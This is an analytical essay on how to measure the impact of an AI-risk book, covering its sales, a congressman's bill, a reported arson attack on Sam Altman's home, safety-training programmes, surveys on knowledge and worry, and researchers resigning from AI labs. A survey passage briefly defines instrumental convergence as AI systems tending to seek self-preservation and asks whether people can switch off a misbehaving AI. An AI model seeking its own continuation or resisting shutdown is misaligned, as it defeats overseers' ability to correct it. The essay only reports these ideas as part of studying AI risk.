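MIRI (2025) reports in a fundraising post that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI gives no sales figure there, but says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in. The rank only compares the book with others on sale at the time, so it doesn't show how many copies people bought.

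Some buyers already agreed with the book. MIRI had asked supporters to buy it in its first week, and thanked them in a March 2026 newsletter, writing that without their help the book might never have reached the bestseller list. Sales can overstate the number of readers, since a supporter who buys three copies to raise the book's ranking may read one, give one to a colleague who doesn't finish it, and leave the third unread. Sales can also understate readership, because a library copy or audiobook can have several readers.

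Only about half of the Pennsylvania freshmen read most of Pollan's book. A stranger who finds a free copy of this book has less reason than they did to finish it.

The 1,056 pledges to march on Washington are the closest thing to a count of what readers did. If everyone who pledged had read the book, they would make up about 2% of 50,000 readers or 0.5% of 200,000 (both readership figures are invented). The true share is probably lower, because people could find the pledge without reading the book. The march has no date yet, so turnout can't be compared with the pledges.

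Some readers have met in groups to discuss these books. I'd Rather Be Writing, a blog about technical writing, describes a book club that had read several other books on AI. One member remarked that this book, unlike the others, ended by telling readers to contact their representatives and join protests. The request was clear enough for him to notice, but his remark isn't evidence that he acted on it.

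In online discussions, some readers report having emailed their representatives. One reader asked 15 German libraries to buy the book, and four did. Much of what these readers describe (reviewing the book, lending it, getting it into libraries) spreads the book rather than pressing anyone for a treaty. MIRI asked for this too, and it may be useful, but it leads to letters to Congress only if some readers go on to write them.

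MIRI's post was part of its first fundraising drive in six years, which began within about three months of the book's release. Donation records would show what people did, and MIRI could ask donors whether they had read the book and whether they had given before. MIRI also wrote in the post that it needs to hire someone to measure which of its communications work.

### The book in Congress

A book could affect policy by changing the minds of a few influential readers. MIRI wrote in the same post that several members of Congress had told it the book "had a valuable impact on their thinking", but added that it "remains to be seen" how far the change would turn into action. MIRI did not name the members, and people tend to be polite about a book when they meet the author's colleagues.

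According to MIRI's newsletter, Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026. In late February, he said he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable, and his announcement referred to the book. Of all the evidence about the book's readers, this announcement comes closest to what its authors wanted.

But a politician who already wanted to regulate AI would also find a bestseller on the subject useful. To judge the book's effect, one would want to know what Sherman had said about AI before September 2025 and whether he already had a bill in mind. His bill also covers only the United States. MIRI welcomed it as a positive sign but insisted that international coordination is necessary.

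Yudkowsky and Soares also joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. A two-minute extract spread widely on Twitter. Any persuasion here came from the conversation rather than from reading the book. Having written a bestseller may have helped Yudkowsky and Soares get the meeting, and the book could have had that effect even if Sanders never read it.

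### Other reasons people worried in 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory tracked a rise in public awareness from December 2022, and that rise began well before the book came out. Several things contributed to it after publication.

*The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears, opened in American cinemas on 26 March 2026. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive by some people in AI safety to sponsor social media posts and work with influencers. An eight-week fellowship required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, including job losses and catastrophe. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was holding back a model called Mythos from general release that month because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

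Many people objected to AI for local reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict data centres over the summer. A resident who doesn't want a data centre next door may never have heard that AI could cause extinction, but if she writes to her governor, a count of letters about AI will include hers.

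Fortune also uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade" to try to explain why a safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic attracted so much attention in September. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. If that happened with AI risk, the book might have contributed a lot by being early and prominent, or it might have been one more repetition of a claim that was already spreading.

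These influences also overlap with the book. The YouTuber Hank Green, whom the Inquirer names as a partner in the influencer campaign, interviewed Soares about it. MIRI lists the interview among its favourites. 80,000 Hours made a video based on the book's arguments and disaster scenario. Someone who watched both might know the argument better than someone who bought the book and read only half of it.

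The translations' different release dates offer one way to separate the book's effect from other influences. MIRI's newsletter gives release dates of 24 March 2026 for the Dutch edition, 2 April for the Brazilian and 22 April for the Japanese. A researcher could count letters to legislators or donations in each country each week and check whether they rose after the local release, much as Jacobsen compared areas near cinemas with areas far from them. Only a fairly large effect would show up, and publicity for the English edition had already reached all three countries.

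### Readers who founded AI companies

Yudkowsky's writing and concern about AI risk seem to have helped start at least one of the leading AI companies, whose work he and Soares want to stop.

Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014, a few weeks after it came out, and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also said that year that "we are summoning the demon", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December, Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI.

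This shows that two of the founders knew the book and took the danger seriously before they started the company. A May 2015 email from Altman to Musk, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, helps explain why they started it despite the danger. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Bostrom had warned, however, that projects racing one another would be tempted to neglect safety.

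In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), had helped DeepMind find funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was there and should know, but he was writing more than seven years later and was teasing Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI was a disaster.

Yudkowsky is credited with helping DeepMind, but he did so by bringing people together in person, which had little to do with reading. DeepMind's founders started the London laboratory in 2010, four years before *Superintelligence* was published. They met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by MIRI under its former name.

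There were other reasons to start OpenAI. Researchers had made rapid progress with neural networks since 2012, Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, and Musk had already invested in DeepMind and talked with one of its founders about the dangers. Somebody would very likely have set up a well-funded rival to Google even without Bostrom's work. Writing on AI risk probably had more influence on who founded OpenAI, and on its original form as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity, than on whether anybody would try to build advanced AI.

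Founders like these are a problem for anyone who measures a book's success by how many people it convinces. Platformer notes that in 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On a survey like the one at Soares's Harvard talk, all three would count as agreeing with the main point, even though they run companies that Soares wants to stop.

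Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey has the same problem. OpenAI was in the second tier of influences, mainly because it employed some of the respondents, who tended to say that working there had increased the good they did. The survey therefore counted some careers as beneficial that MIRI would now like to end.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, setting a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that, according to a federal complaint, officers found the man carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending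 extinction".

California prosecutors charged him with offences including two counts of attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges involving an unregistered firearm and explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

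His lawyer told reporters in July that he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which can let a defendant get treatment instead of standing trial, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that his parents said his mental health problems had begun recently and that he had never harmed anyone. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted. Both accounts could be true, since a person can plan while psychotic.

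It is less clear what he had read than some commentary suggests. In January he gave an interview to Longview Investigations, whose reporters had found him on the online forum of Stop AI, a protest group. He had moved from political videos to those of AI safety advocates, and credited "the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy". Longview's published account mentions videos but no book. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearMarkets, reports that the document he carried cites Amodei, the head of an AI company, on how soon powerful AI might arrive and on a 25% chance that things go very badly.

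The only direct link between him and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a report by Garry's List, a partisan website, that he recommended the book on the forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Nobody has confirmed this. The same article says he held six community roles in PauseAI, but PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had no role, attended no events and posted 34 messages on a forum that anyone could join.

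He had joined that forum about two years before the attack, well over a year before the book was published. If he read the book, it can't have been what first made him worry about AI. It might have made him more worried, but nothing made public so far shows that it did.

Some people blamed the book anyway. Wright reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the book's title, which he misquoted. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, concluded from the man's forum posts that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. This argument is more serious because it concerns years of exposure rather than a single book, and the man did tell Longview that arguments about existential risk had drawn him in.

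Wright replies that writers aren't morally responsible for crimes they neither urged nor intended, though it is fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely. He sees no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a bigger cause than the perception that rich and powerful people were keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. Duffy notes that three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". That suggests a grievance about local construction rather than fear of extinction.

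One attack also cannot establish a rate. Suppose writing and videos about AI risk did cause this attack, and caused no others that year. By the usual statistical standard, the long-run average could still be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks a year. Calculating the risk per reader would also require knowing how many people had read or watched the material, and MIRI says that interviews with the authors alone have had millions of views. None of these calculations could show whether this man would have attacked someone else over some other fear.

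Safety groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible", and Longview reports that Yudkowsky also condemned it strongly and urged young people not to imitate it. PauseAI also argued that movements like its own make violence less likely, because they give frightened people who want to act a peaceful way to do so.

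According to Duffy, Stop AI says the accused asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. He had found two organisations that asked for peaceful action, and had known about one of them for two years. As far as PauseAI knows, he never took part in any of its campaigns.

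## Technical study compared with popular reading

People who spend weeks studying AI safety probably do more about AI risk than people who read a popular book, as the information-deficit model predicts. More than a third of the people accepted to one course in 2022 were working in the field two years later. But most of those who joined the field had wanted to before they enrolled, so the course accounts for only part of this result. Outside such courses, people who know more about a technology don't reliably worry more about it. Even the specialists who worry most about AI disagree about what to do. In 2026, some of them resigned from AI companies while colleagues who shared their fears stayed.

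### Three programmes and their results

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers 342 people accepted onto the organisation's course about getting AI systems to do what people intend. In early 2024, BlueDot surveyed them and checked their websites and LinkedIn pages. It counted 123 working more or less full time on AI safety, up from 18 when they applied.

Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. Those 20 are about 6% of the people BlueDot accepted, whereas 36% of those accepted were in the field by 2024.

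The true effect could be smaller than 6%, because BlueDot was judging its own course and some of the 20 might have changed direction anyway after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and drew many people's attention to AI. But it could also be larger, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot says that it helped them find useful jobs sooner, which also counts as an effect.

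The course cost about £150,000, or £440 a student. That is about £1,400 for each newcomer, or £7,500 for each of the 20 who hadn't planned to join. At £15 a copy, £7,500 would buy 500 books, so giving away books would match the course if one recipient in 500 changed careers because of the book. Nobody knows whether any book does that well.

ARENA, a five-week programme in London, teaches machine-learning skills to people who want to do technical safety research. Twenty-six people finished it in June 2026. Six of them had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were partway through a hiring process, and ARENA credits the course with two of those opportunities. Participants also became more confident that technical safety work was the right career for them (from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10), but ARENA measured this on the last day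 of the course.

MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that in an earlier survey, 78% of 72 alumni described their work as alignment research. Only 46% of alumni had replied. The true share would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90% if all of them were in it. In a later analysis of a 2025 survey, MATS treats such figures as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

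| Programme | Applicants | Places | Reported result | Commitment beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 | 450 | 342 offers | 123 in the field by 2024 | 18 already in the field, and 85 of the 105 newcomers wanted to join |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 27 started, 26 finished | 6 with full-time jobs in the field | All 6 had offers before the course |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 offers | About 80% of earlier alumni in the field | About 26% of applicants had applied before |

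### Picking people who would have gone anyway

These programmes look for commitment. ARENA chooses applicants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and it advertises mainly where people already know about the subject. Eight of its 26 participants came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. People who reapply after a rejection probably don't need a fellowship to interest them in the subject.

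None of the results above includes a comparison of alumni with rejected applicants, which would help but could also mislead. Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom will end up in AI safety whether or not they are admitted. The staff are good at spotting commitment, so 35 of the 50 people they admit come from those 200. Afterwards, 40 of the 50 fellows work in the field, but 35 of them would have done so anyway.

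- fellows who work in the field: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%
- fellows who would have done so anyway: 35 ÷ 50 = 70%
- effect of the fellowship: 80% − 70% = 10 percentage points
- rejected applicants who work in the field: (200 − 35) ÷ 950 = 17%

Comparing the fellows with the rejected applicants would give an estimated effect of 63 points, more than six times the true effect, because the staff were good at selecting applicants who would have had better outcomes even without the fellowship.

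It would be better to compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. MATS (2026) put about 63 people on a waiting list for its summer programme, and its analysis suggests that luck plays a large part in who gets a place. Over three rounds of admissions, scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. MATS could follow the people on the waiting list for a few years and compare their careers with those of the people it admitted. With about 120 people admitted and 63 on the waiting list, a comparison using one year's applicants could reliably detect only a difference of 20 percentage points or more, so MATS would need to combine applicants from several years.

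Even if technical programs had a large effect on careers, the knowledge they teach might not be the cause. When the MATS fellowship asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from a mentor. A reader who taught herself the same material at home would gain the skills but not the stronger CV, the contacts or the reference.

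She might not finish the material, either. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a programme built around weekly Saturday sessions, put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 42% on average. One ARENA participant wrote that the main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen." This fits the suggestion that reading groups might help people act on a book.

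### Few readers can become researchers

Most people who buy a book on AI risk could not follow this path even if they wanted to. ARENA tests applicants' programming and admits about one in twenty. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers were extremely selective, partly because AI was raising the standard human researchers had to meet. If 2% of the 100,000 readers in the first section's invented example applied to MATS, the number of applicants for its 120 places would nearly double.

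Some useful work is non-technical, and BlueDot Impact now starts most students on a course in strategy. It says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. But the results from all three programmes concern careers and don't show whether graduates write to legislators more often than other people do. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a survey of 61 people in which respondents with a connection to an introductory safety course mostly said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship next. More reading and further degrees were also common answers. Study seems to lead people towards joining the field, while MIRI mostly wants ordinary readers to put pressure on politicians.

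### Does understanding AI make people more worried?

Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% replied. The resulting paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Among respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, or that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves.

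Knowing AI safety terms was only weakly linked to people's views on risk. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. None of the three safety terms in the analysis had a statistically significant link with agreeing that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, perhaps because most respondents (77%) agreed.

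About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field knew through a fellowship. They know these terms because of their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, while academics averaged 3.3. A small group whose answers differ that much from the rest could produce much of the correlation, even if learning the terms never changed anybody's mind.

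Other technical knowledge was associated with less worry. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised tool from statistics, were more likely to say that human-level AI was too far away to worry about (the correlation was 0.28). Technical study may therefore have opposite effects depending on the subject. A course in machine learning teaches how today's systems work and fail, while a course in AI safety teaches arguments about systems that don't exist yet. The results also depend on who signs up for each course.

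Field also randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short passages, including a mainstream news article that avoided the topic of extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the changes weren't statistically significant, and the four passages had about the same effect. Only 87 people remained by that stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits the pattern in Soares's Harvard audience, where newcomers changed their views much more than self-described experts did.

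In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel tested how well people understood AI and asked how willing they were to use it. Across six studies and a comparison of countries, people who understood less were usually more willing. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, especially when it did things that seem to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The difference in willingness shrank or reversed for tasks that don't seem to require such qualities.

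People with low AI literacy were more willing to use AI, even though they tended to think it less capable and less ethical and to fear its effects on humanity more. This is a reason to doubt that a frightening book would reduce chatbot use, since many people evidently fear AI and use it anyway. A plain explanation of how chatbots produce their answers might discourage readers more. But these studies mostly compare people who already differ in what they know, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would make them use it less.

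There is also evidence that trust in AI doesn't rise or fall steadily with knowledge of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task in which they could change their answers after seeing advice, sometimes from an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A popular book could take a reader from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which people in this experiment trusted it too readily. But a book about AI killing everyone seems unlikely to build such trust, so the result may not carry over.

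### Knowledge and agreement on other technologies

Researchers have spent much longer studying the broader question of whether informed people think differently about science and technology. In *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (2008), Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science in general, but the correlation was only about 0.08, which means knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The relation also varied considerably between technologies.

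People who knew more about science usually liked it more. If attitudes to AI followed the same pattern, teaching people science would make them very slightly less inclined to oppose AI, which is the opposite of what someone trying to warn the public would want.

The same tendency is much clearer in opposition to genetically modified food. For *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed these foods and how well they understood them, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The strongest opponents scored lowest on the test and rated their own understanding highest. The pattern was similar for gene therapy but not for climate change.

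Most scientists think that genetically modified food is safe to eat and that climate change is dangerous, so there is no reason to expect knowledge to affect people's worry about both in the same way. Experts are divided on AI, so the results for food can't settle whether people who worry about AI are ignorant or well informed. But they do suggest that a reader who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may think she understands AI much better than she does, which could make her more willing to act and harder to correct if she is wrong.

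Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the information-deficit model directly in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012). They asked 1,540 Americans to rate how serious a risk climate change was, from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. If ignorance explained why people weren't worried, those who scored higher on the tests should have been more worried, but they were very slightly less worried.

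Kahan and colleagues also measured people's values, and found that the average combined opposite trends in two groups. Higher scores went with slightly more worry among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, but with less worry among those who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom. The gap between the groups was widest among the highest scorers.

Kahan and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the earlier argument about letters to senators. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if it differs from her group's. It therefore makes sense for her to use whatever scientific skill she has to defend the group's beliefs. The survey can't show that people were doing this, because it recorded their opinions only once and didn't teach them anything.

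Knowledge doesn't always divide people like this. In *Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics* (2017), Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found the same division on subjects that had become part of political or religious identity, including climate change and evolution. They found little sign of it on nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

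AI risk may still be a relatively nonpartisan issue. A Republican governor and a Democratic one both moved against data centres in the summer of 2026, and conservatives and liberals responded to some of the same messages in focus groups. While that remains true, a course or book could plausibly move readers of both parties in the same direction. If AI safety became one party's cause, well-informed readers in the other party might become the hardest to persuade.

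### People who study what they ought to do

None of these surveys measured conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust looked for a link between studying ethics and conduct. They asked 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, all in the United States, about eating meat, giving to charity, voting, donating blood and organs, and several other things. They checked some of the answers against records or direct tests.

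The ethicists held stricter opinions on some subjects. About 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance. Ethicists did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any of the subjects. The link between what people said about giving to charity and what they reported giving was weakest among the ethicists.

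Studying ethics may still have an effect. People might go into ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and they might have behaved worse without it. Students in philosophy courses at Riverside bought less meat after a single class on the ethics of eating it. But a person can study an argument for decades, accept it and still behave much like her colleagues.

Yoshua Bengio's history is similar. He had ample technical knowledge as one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for a long time he minimised colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm. He changed course only when ChatGPT came out and he saw that a machine could already do something he had expected to take much longer.

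### Specialists who share the fear and disagree about what to do

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had researched how to train AI models, as he had previously done at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but were locked in a race to be first.

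Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," but neither he nor Hubinger resigned with Coxon.

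The case for staying at an AI company starts from the race between companies. If careful people leave, the companies can replace them with less careful ones, and if a careful company stops, its rivals will carry on. Employees also see models and data that outsiders don't, which Bengio concedes is a real reason to continue. Joe Carlsmith, who had written long reports on how AI might seek power, accepted this sort of reasoning when he left a grantmaker for Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says his job would be to help design the character of the company's AI model, Claude.

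Employees may also be able to change company policy, because skilled researchers are scarce and executives have reason to keep them happy. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI researchers say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Its president also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

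The evidence for this influence comes mostly from the researchers themselves. A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI's positions depend on what the company sees in its technology. Executives were also responding to a public backlash and to safety incidents. OpenAI fired three employees that week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the allegations were true, employees who stay at the company in order to object can do so only as long as it employs them.

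People who have left AI companies doubt that safety work inside a company can make up for the race between them. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thinks independent checks must come first, because he doesn't expect politicians to restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what is happening in them. He sympathises with former colleagues who feel they must either leave their jobs to less conscientious people or risk taking part in enormous harm.

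Bengio objects that safety research can keep the race going. He writes that it sometimes conflicts with a company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that it isn't slowing development enough. David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned at the start of October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports Robinson's complaint that the company was rushing from one launch to the next. Robinson wants AI firms to adopt the slow planning and layers of backup that nuclear plants use. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

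Both sides have an interest in the argument, though this doesn't show that either is wrong. Leading researchers can earn enormous sums by staying, which gives them a reason to find the arguments for staying convincing. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and he tells readers that it and similar groups lack "people like you."

Bengio's letter to specialists is an attempt to change what they do. Coxon, Benton and Robinson had all left before he published it, as had the staff whose earlier departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February Barrett (2026) covered in *AI safety shake-up*, so none of these departures is evidence that the letter worked. Even resignations after 8 October would be hard to credit to it, because safety staff were already leaving that year.

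A researcher's resignation can be useful mainly because colleagues who stay can support the warning. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's announcement, although company chiefs' calls for a slowdown added to it. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan points out that this time senior people still at Anthropic confirmed some of what Coxon had said, and they were harder to dismiss as disgruntled former employees.

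### How often people act and how much good it does

A count of career changes among these specialists would record Coxon's resignation as one action and Hubinger's decision to stay as none, although staying may be just as deliberate. It would count Carlsmith's move to Anthropic and Benton's move out of it equally. The count would measure how often people take large actions, but not whether those actions made the world safer.

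The same problem affects the courses. ARENA teaches skills that are useful for both safety research and general AI development, so it tries to select people who will choose safety. MIRI has doubts about alignment research and would object to some of the safety jobs too. A letter to a senator achieves far less than a good researcher might, but it is also much less likely to help build the AI its writer fears.

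Suppose a course sends 20 people into the field who would not otherwise have gone. Ten join safety teams at AI companies and ten join independent organisations. Someone who thinks all of this work does good might score each person as +1, while someone who holds a stronger version of Bengio's view might score each of the ten at companies as −1.

- all the work helps: 10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 20
- the company jobs do harm: 10 × 1 − 10 × 1 = 0

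Both would agree that the course had changed 20 careers. Even a perfect trial, with random assignment and complete records, would not reduce their disagreement about whether the course had done any good.

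## Campaigns for private precautions against other hazards

Hardly anyone disputes the aim of campaigns for precautions such as wearing seat belts, whereas specialists disagree about whether taking a job at an AI company makes the world safer. Researchers can also count how many people complied by looking into cars or logging clicks on fake phishing emails. Campaigns that only gave information mostly changed behavior very little. Heavily repeated anti-smoking advertising did better, and seat-belt laws did better than any of the campaigns.

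### Seat belts

In the early 1970s Leon Robertson and colleagues tested seat-belt advertising in an American community with two cable-television networks designed for marketing studies. For nine months, households on one cable saw messages urging them to wear belts, while households on the other didn't. Observers watched drivers from both groups and found no significant difference in belt use. The drivers didn't know they were being observed, so they are very unlikely to have changed their behavior to suit the researchers.

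Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, found much the same with radio and television announcements. After observing 22,000 vehicles and interviewing 2,000 people by telephone, Fleischer concluded that the announcements had done little to change seat belt use or attitudes.

Repeating a message had no observable effect on seat belt use in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages* (Waller, Li and colleagues, 1983). Volunteers attended a session about the risk of a crash and then phoned in 15 times to hear a recording of the message. Observers checked whether they were wearing belts as they arrived at the sessions and left. People who heard the messages did become more likely to name accidents as a major health problem. But the researchers aimed for only about 40 people in each group, so they could reliably have detected only a very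 large effect of any one message on belt use, such as a rise from 15% to 43%.

Marist Poll cites a 1985 study for carmakers in which 86% of Americans said that seat belts saved lives but only 41% used them. The 41% figure may be too high, since a government survey of 19 cities that year found that 23% of drivers used belts.

Laws had a much larger effect. Waller and colleagues report that belt use in the United Kingdom rose from between 30% and 40% to at least 95% after it became compulsory. In the United States, the first state law took effect in New York in December 1984. Drivers' belt use rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990, and Marist Poll notes that public health officials linked much of the increase to state laws and fines. By 2025, 91.3% of adults in front seats wore belts, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a report from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA also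 found that belt use is higher in states where police can stop a driver for a seat-belt violation alone.

Advertisers also claim some of the credit for the rise in seat belt use in the 1980s. AEF's *Seat Belt Education (1985-Present)*, an advertising foundation's account, links it to a campaign featuring two crash-test dummies, Vince and Larry. But the campaign began in 1985, just as other states were following New York in passing seat belt laws, so the national figures don't show how much of the rise came from each. The cable experiment is a reason to give most of the credit to the laws.

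Repeated personal messages may work better than television. *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports on 218 young adults who didn't always wear a seat belt. After six weeks of text messages, 41% said they always wore one, against 20% of a comparison group. Belt use was self-reported, so a demand effect could explain part of the gap.

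### Training people to spot fraudulent email

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or other access. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks a link in them. The lesson gives people immediate feedback on their own mistake, which a book can't do.

The largest trial with a proper comparison group for each kind of phishing lesson took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees, whom the hospital system had randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups each saw a different kind of lesson when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message.

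Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points, from roughly 14% to 12%. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees also had to take a longer security course every year, but those who had recently finished it did no better than those who were overdue.

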